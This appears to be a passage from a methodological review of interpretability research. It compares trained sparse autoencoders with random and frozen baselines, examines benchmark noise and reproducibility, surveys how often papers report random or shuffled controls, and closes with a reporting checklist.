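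An SAE can rebuild the data without the true features because it has 3,200 directions to cover only 100 dimensions. Even in a random dictionary, the direction closest to a given example will usually have a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, which accounts for 12% of its squared length. Another direction can then account for part of what remains, and twenty such steps could in principle cover most of the example's squared length.

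In the test with unequal frequencies, the most common features appeared in about 1 in 16 examples and the rarest in about 1 in 316,000. The SAEs recovered almost only the common ones. Under this distribution, the most common 43% of features account for nearly 99% of feature occurrences, so TopK missed little that affects reconstruction. The most common 8% account for only about 55%, so the other three designs did poorly by this measure too.

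Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active features. They later dismiss that success as an artifact of simple data, because partly random TopK SAEs scored about as well as trained ones on a real language model. This doesn't follow, because scores that can't distinguish learned features from random ones also can't show that the trained TopK SAE failed to find the true ones. TopK was also the best of the four on another synthetic dataset with correlated features.

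### Partly random SAEs on a language model

The researchers then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, along with three baselines. The frozen decoder has fixed random directions, so training changes only the encoder. The frozen encoder has fixed random weights, and training adjusts only its activation thresholds and the decoder. The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions, and training can move each one only while its cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at or above 0.8. The idea for this baseline came from an ordinary SAE's training run. After 5% of training, most of the SAE's directions had barely moved, but it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end.

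The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE has 73,728 features, about 160 of which are active at a time. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
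| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

According to the paper's summary, the baselines match trained SAEs in automated explanation (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the explanation and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the probing score comes from the frozen decoder. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on all three. Taking the best of several baselines for each measure overstates their performance, just as reporting the best of several layers overstates a probe's.

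Across both models, the trained sparse autoencoder explained significantly more variance than the frozen one in all 30 comparisons. It was significantly better at one-feature probing in 21 of them and at causal editing in 20. So training usually helps, though often by less than one would expect if these scores depended on finding the model's true features.

In some settings, trained and frozen SAEs scored almost the same on the causal editing test, probably because editing barely worked with any of them. One frozen SAE on Llama-3-8B seems to have failed completely, since it explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of exactly 50%. Its editing score was still 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the frozen ones 0.49 to 0.51.

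### How random the baselines are

Each of these baselines still trains a large part of the SAE. Under the soft-frozen rule, a direction can turn by up to 37 degrees, so it can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 to an initially unrelated concept. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any random starting direction has a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given concept is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and conclude that the soft-frozen SAE can't align with meaningful features. Their calculation rules out a close match but not a similarity of 0.6.

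With a stricter limit of 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of about 0.3, explained variance fell to 0.691 and one-feature probing to 0.637, but causal editing was still 0.681. A high editing score therefore requires only a little learning in the decoder.

The encoder can still learn in both decoder baselines, and two of the scores depend only on the encoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) showed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a trained SAE among its features. Chanin also tested an SAE with a random encoder and decoder, using a threshold that kept the number of active features the same. The tests come from SAEBench, the standard set of SAE benchmarks. The last two tests measure the effect of removing features to correct a biased probe or to damage one probe without affecting similar ones.

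| Test | Trained | Decoder shuffled | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, larger version | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated explanation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Correcting a biased probe | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Damaging one probe only | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder made no difference to probing or automated explanation. Freezing the decoder therefore tests those scores only indirectly, by forcing the encoder to work with random directions. Freezing the encoder tests them more directly, and it did much worse at automated explanation, with only about 30% of features scoring above 0.7.

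The fully random SAE scored lower than the trained one on all six tests, although the gap on the last test was only about one and a half times the variation between reruns. Its causal editing score was 0.291, while the frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues scored between 0.55 and 0.73 on the same layer of the same model. The SAEs and settings differ, but this second gap is large enough to suggest that much of a frozen SAE's score comes from its trained part.

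The frozen baselines show that a high score isn't enough to establish that an SAE's features are meaningful, because an SAE with largely random directions can score nearly as well. A trained SAE's features may still be meaningful, since two SAEs can get the same score for different reasons. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation rather than a verdict on SAEs.

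### Noise in the benchmarks

Chanin also measured how much the scores vary when nothing about the SAE changes. With one run each, two SAEs must differ by at least 0.035 in one-feature probing for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. For automated explanation, the threshold is 0.016 when 1,000 features are scored. Korznikov and colleagues scored only 200 features in a single run, which makes the result noisier, so their gap of 0.03 between the trained and soft-frozen SAEs may be within the noise.

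The two tests that remove features had more serious problems. When they removed 500 features, scores fell as the SAE trained. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features of synthetic data, but the test for correcting a biased probe ranked it below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests. The larger version of sparse probing, with 113 datasets, was the most reliable, but it still separated variants of the same SAE design poorly. A benchmark can therefore distinguish a trained SAE from a random one and still be a poor guide to which of two trained SAEs is better.

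### Agreement between training runs

If an SAE finds real features, training it again from a different random start should find mostly the same ones. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, pairs the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize the total cosine similarity between their directions. It reports the average similarity of the pairs and calculates the same average for two random dictionaries of the same size.

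Random dictionaries score above zero because their directions are paired by best match. Two random dictionaries with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions would have an average similarity of roughly 0.3 after pairing. An SAE study that reported 0.3 in that setting would have found no more agreement than chance, although 0.3 might look like weak agreement compared with zero.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* finds that, with limited training, the SAEs' reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving while the similarity between runs was still within 1.5% of the level for random dictionaries. Longer training increased the similarity, but agreement about when features are active lagged behind. A researcher who stopped training when the reconstruction error levelled off could therefore have a dictionary that another run wouldn't reproduce.

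### A result repeated with a random dictionary

Researchers can also rerun a study with a random dictionary in place of the SAE and see whether the conclusion changes. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, did this in a study of how fine-tuning on examples of function calls changes Qwen3-1.7B. They recorded which pairs of SAE features, one in layer 14 and one in layer 22, were active together on 500 prompts, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. They then compared models two at a time by measuring the share of pairs that appeared in only one of the two sets. This share was about 6% between the original model and the fine-tuned ones, and 3.4% to 3.8% between fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random seed.

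The researchers could still detect the effect of fine-tuning with a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity, so detecting the change doesn't depend on features the SAE has learned. They did need the trained SAE to describe the change, and with it they found that most of the lost pairs involved one feature for numbers, spaces and markup. They tested only one random dictionary and compared the change with the variation between reinforcement-learning runs rather than between fine-tuning runs.

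The main comparison also used only four reruns, so its p-value can't be below 1/5, however large the change. The researchers later made 20 reruns, which lowered that limit to 1/21, and all 20 differed more from the original model than from one another.

### Where trained features beat random ones

The clearest success against a fully random dictionary comes from Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*. They matched items that different systems describe differently, such as "trainstation" in one database and "RailwayStation" in another, or the same theorem in two proof languages. They passed each item through Gemma-2-9B, converted the activations to SAE features and gave more weight to features active on few items. They then ranked candidate matches by similarity. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the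 right match, so it is 1 if the right match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

| Task | Activations without an SAE | Random dictionary | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean to Metamath (proof languages) | 0.210 | 0.146 | 0.661 |
| Lean to HOL Light (proof languages) | 0.539 | 0.349 | 0.898 |
| Arabic to English terms | 0.595 | 0.425 | 0.722 |
| NELL to DBpedia (databases) | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.976 |

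The random dictionary had the same number of features as the SAE, the same weighting and nearly the same number of active features. Before running the comparison, the researchers decided that their claim about learned features would stand only if the SAE did significantly better on at least 12 of 16 tests. They ran 17 tests, and the SAE won 16 and tied on one programming language.

The weighting was essential, because without it the SAE did worse than an unweighted random dictionary on Lean to Metamath and on all three tasks with foreign-language terms. A researcher who compared only the unweighted versions could have concluded that learned features were useless for these tasks. The random dictionary had no trained parts, though, so a frozen SAE would be a harder baseline. A model trained specifically for retrieval did better than the SAE on eight of the paper's measures, mostly in formal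 mathematics.

An SAE can beat random directions and still do worse than a simpler method. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tests 15 SAEs for steering an astronomy model. All 15 did better than random directions of the same norm, which recovered 13.4% of the effect. But 13 of them did worse than the difference between average activations in two conditions, which doesn't require an SAE. Changing only the SAE's random seed moved the result by up to 18.4 percentage points, and steering more strongly with random directions raised their result to 48%.

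*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tests SAE features for probing under difficult conditions, such as few examples or unreliable labels. The features sometimes helped on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes brought no consistent improvement.

A random baseline can also separate the useful features of an SAE from the rest. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* studies a small network that forecasts the price swings implied by stock-market options. Standard methods found five families of concepts that appeared reliably across training runs. The researchers intervened on single features and compared the effect on the forecast with that of random features from the same SAE. Only one family, which describes how far an option's agreed price is from the current market price, had a larger effect, at 4.49 times the random level. The features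 for the other families had no more effect than random ones, even though probes on the SAE's features predicted several of those concepts with an R² of 0.27 to 0.49.

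## How often papers report the comparison

The most direct count covers machine learning in general, not internal signals. Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018) screened 679 abstracts from the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) for new methods that learn to predict labels, excluding work that dealt only with non-tabular data such as time series. Of the final 121 papers, 11 reported an "uninformed" baseline, meaning any stand-in for guessing, and 110 (91%) did not. About 55% compared the new method with the best existing one, 32% gave confidence intervals, and 3% formally tested the difference.

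Two reviewers read each paper, and a third read it if they disagreed. On the question about guessing, two of the three pairs of reviewers agreed fairly well, but the third pair had a kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Kappa can be low when nearly every answer is "no", even if the reviewers rarely disagree. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but most of these papers probably didn't have such a baseline.

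Király and colleagues argue that without this baseline, a new method and all its rivals could be worse than guessing. This is unlikely to go unnoticed on a standard dataset, because any reader can work out that guessing among ten equally common labels is right 10% of the time. Readers usually can't work out the chance level for an internal signal, which may depend on how many layers the researchers tried or how long a DNA motif is. Leaving out the baseline would matter more there, but the review doesn't show how often papers on internal signals do this.

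### Genomics

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, made a much larger count, covering research that uses machine learning to study genes and proteins. They searched a database of scientific papers for abstracts that combined a term such as "feature importance" or "attention mechanism" with one for genomics and one for machine learning. They found 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, read the full text of each paper and filled in seven fields, guided by ten worked examples. A second pass checked the answers against the text. One of the researchers coded 100 papers by hand, and the model's answers matched 98% of the time.

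According to this mapping, 86% of the papers used only one explanation method. Nearly half relied on someone judging whether the explanation made sense, and 2.81% tested it in a laboratory. Most papers showed one to three successes, usually without saying whether the researchers had looked at other cases. These figures are approximate because the search also matches papers that mention interpretability without explaining a model, and Zhou and colleagues don't describe any step that removes them.

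None of the seven fields records whether a paper compared its explanations with random or shuffled ones. The fields cover the methods, their number, the reason for choosing them, the type of validation, the number of successes, and whether and how the method failed. A random control could at best count as "others" under type of validation, along with several unrelated checks. The mapping of 3,575 papers therefore doesn't show how often papers make this comparison, but repeating the procedure with one more field could.

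The paper recommends comparing importance scores with random scores, and comparing the effect of masking the top-ranked positions with that of masking random ones. But Han and Kim point out that its own scores for how well explanations overlap with known motifs have no random baseline or shuffled-sequence control. Han and Kim agree with the guidelines and conclude that the problem isn't a lack of awareness.

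A missing baseline can also make a result look too weak. Zhou and colleagues compared the 20 positions that different methods ranked highest, dividing the number of positions two methods shared by the number that either one picked. The most similar pair scored 0.494, which they describe as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions. But two lists of 20 with that score share about 13 positions. By chance, they would share fewer than one on average, for a score of 0.020, as Han and Kim calculate for sequences of 512 letters.

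### Causal claims

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited papers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the parts that produce it. They checked whether the papers state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experiment would support its causal claim. For example, researchers may copy activations into one attention head, see the answer change and conclude that this head normally produces the answer. That conclusion assumes the copied activations didn't set off another, usually inactive route through the network.

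None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu picked by hand had a section on the assumptions behind causal claims, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a validation score, such as the effect of removing a component, as support for a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumes. One person classified all the papers.

Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section on assumptions. They counted 19 to 26 papers that used a validation score in this way, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, and an abstract can't show whether the paper has such a section, so finding none in 30 papers adds little to the earlier finding of none in ten. Lin and Liu say that their samples can't estimate how common the problem is in the wider literature.

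The audit recorded whether papers stated their assumptions. It didn't record whether they ran random baselines, so a paper could pass or fail regardless of whether it compared its circuit with random ones.

### Language models

No one appears to have published a count of how many papers on probes, confidence scores or monitors for language models report random or shuffled baselines. The figures from 2017 conference papers or from genomics can't replace that count. Belinkov describes the kinds of comparison that probing studies use but doesn't count them. *Confidence Without Cause* describes comparisons with random directions and surface features as common in probing work, but it also gives no count.

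The closest counts don't measure how often papers compare a model's internal signals with random or shuffled baselines. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examines a random sample of 40 technical reports on language models with downloadable weights. Of 73 claims about the models' design or training, 19 (26%) came with a controlled comparison of the model with and without the feature. Only four of the 40 reports mentioned more than one training run or gave the spread across runs. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) evaluates 30 pieces of interpretability research, by people and by AI agents, on whether their claims fit their evidence, whether others can reproduce them and whether they generalise.

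*Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (2026) covers 38 papers on systems that choose which model should answer a question or when to defer. It found that none released the model's individual outputs and 17 described their scoring rule well enough for others to reproduce it. Readers who have the signal's score and right-or-wrong label for each example can add a shuffled baseline after publication, but otherwise they have to rely on whatever comparison the researchers chose to run.

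In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 101 papers, about 20 from each year from 2019 to 2023, and checked them for nine types of design and reporting problem. They found 427 instances, and only one paper had none. A similar audit of probing papers, with one question about random baselines and another about output confidence, would provide most of the evidence missing here.

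### Signs of change

Some recent papers treat these controls as routine. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* and *Refit the Probe* both report control tasks for their probes in an appendix. In both papers, the control probes match the real ones in design and training, so they have the same opportunity to fit their labels.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 methods for detecting hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, with controls on six datasets. In four of the datasets, the prompt already contains both a correct and a false answer. A score based only on the similarity of the answers' wording had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, two of these four.

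In the other two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, models wrote their answers freely, and the wording score was at chance. Two probes trained with labels still worked on HaluBench, with AUROCs of up to 0.91, while methods trained without labels were close to chance. On RAGTruth, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

The results on HaluEval show that its correct and hallucinated answers differ in wording, so a high score there is weak evidence that a method detects hallucinations. Two signals can have the same AUROC for different reasons, so the results don't confirm Hussain and Kantarcioglu's suggestion that every successful method relies on wording. Their wording score also uses the reference answer, which a detector in real use wouldn't have.

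The paper is also unclear about its shuffled baseline. The introduction says the researchers ran permutation tests for every combination of method and dataset, but the methods section describes 30 label shuffles only for results above 0.85, and reports their average. With 30 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.032, and readers can't tell from an average how high a score could get by chance.

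None of these papers shows how common the practice has become. A search for work on baselines will mostly find papers that use them, so it could return many careful studies even if only a small share of papers report the comparison.

### Easy and hard controls

Even a full count of papers with a random baseline would provide little evidence of how many used a demanding one. A random direction is easy to test and rarely casts doubt on the result. A fitted measure of output confidence takes more work and may perform about as well as the probe. In *Confidence Without Cause*, the probe beat a probe on the input embeddings by 0.19 AUROC but beat fitted token entropy by only 0.03. A paper could leave out the entropy comparison without stating anything false, but its readers would then think much more highly of the probe.

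In the same study, the researchers switched off four attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B on 20 groups of physics problems where changing the value of an irrelevant detail had strongly lowered the model's confidence. They measured the share of this drop that disappeared. A share of 1 means the whole drop disappeared, and a share above 1 means the model became more confident with the changed value than with the original. They then tried other interventions on the same problems.

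| Change | Share of the drop removed |
|---|---|
| Switch off the four heads | 1.870 |
| Random change of the same size in the same place | 0.021 |
| Activations from an unrelated problem | −0.037 |
| Same intervention in a different layer | 0.374 |
| Activations from a problem with the same answer | 0.405 |
| Activations from a problem with an irrelevant detail that doesn't affect the model | 0.590 |

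The effect is about ninety times that of the random change, but only about three times that in the last row. It exceeds both, so the conclusion that these heads matter is sound. The factor of ninety mostly reflects how little a random change does.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) examines published studies of whether models use the meaning of data in tables, and checks whether the studies' controls fit the claims they support. It covers 25 comparisons, 18 of which made the same type of claim. Of the controls for those 18, one met all three of the paper's requirements, 11 failed at least one, and six were described too vaguely to judge. The paper warns that these counts don't estimate how common the problem is, and that a claim with an unsuitable control may still be true.

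### Reasons for leaving the comparison out

Some researchers regard their work as exploratory, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work that generates hypotheses rather than testing them. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, also think a new field benefits from starting without fixed rules, but argue that this field now has enough experience to set some. The exemption is reasonable as long as the paper, including its abstract, presents the result as a hypothesis rather than a finding.

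Limited compute is a weaker reason to skip these baselines for probes than for other methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that shuffling labels or rotating activations doesn't require retraining the language model. But some comparisons require a lot more training. Testing a sparse autoencoder against an untrained network means training another autoencoder, and the test that removes important pixels requires training new classifiers for every setting. Researchers who omit one of these comparisons to save compute can say so in the paper and limit their claim.

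Others argue that a signal should be judged by its usefulness. If it helps people catch errors, it may not matter whether it reflects anything the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues in response that a test of usefulness can also mislead without a null baseline. The gains from training with random rewards are a clear example.

Zhou and colleagues answer three further defences. The first is that methods such as integrated gradients satisfy mathematical axioms. These axioms guarantee, for instance, that the scores add up to the change in the prediction, but not that they highlight the right part of the DNA. The second is that experts have inspected the explanations, but experts more readily notice and report cases that match their expectations. The third is that an accurate model must have learned the biology, but it may rely on a shortcut such as the overall mix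 of DNA letters.

Reporting standards may not ensure rigour. Lin and Liu acknowledge that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they want minimal guidelines that the community keeps revising, with random models and scrambled labels among the checks. The genomics paper shows that people who write a rule may not follow it in their own analysis.

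A self-assessment may be harder to fill in mechanically if it has to list what remains unproven. Liang and colleagues set four requirements for probes claimed to provide information beyond a model's output, then recorded how far their own audit of routing entropy met each one. One gap they list is that they never established how often their complete decision rule would detect a real effect.

### A short reporting checklist

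These items combine the proposals that apply most directly to internal signals:

1. State whether the claim is about prediction, added information, the effect of training or what the model uses. Lin and Liu ask for causal claims to be explicit in the abstract, with the assumptions behind them in the main text.
2. Give the chance level for the exact score reported. Han and Kim ask for this, and for the score corrected for chance, with every measure of overlap.
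3. Say what each null randomises, and report the uncertainty as well as the main result, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends.
4. Compare the signal with the cheapest predictor that could plausibly explain its success. *Confidence Without Cause* recommends fitting that predictor to the same labels and scoring both on the same resampled examples.
5. If the signal supposedly adds to the model's output, say exactly which output information the baseline has. Liang and colleagues also require researchers to fit and select both predictors by the score they report, and to use a null that takes the output into account.
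6. Report how often the test would detect a real effect and how often it gives a false alarm, using the same decision rule as the study, which Liang and colleagues also require.
7. Before showing how predictions change as inputs are removed, give the prediction with everything removed. Han and Kim found a network that still predicted binding when every letter was masked.
8. Report results for all test examples, including failures, and explain how any illustrations were chosen, as Zhou and colleagues recommend.
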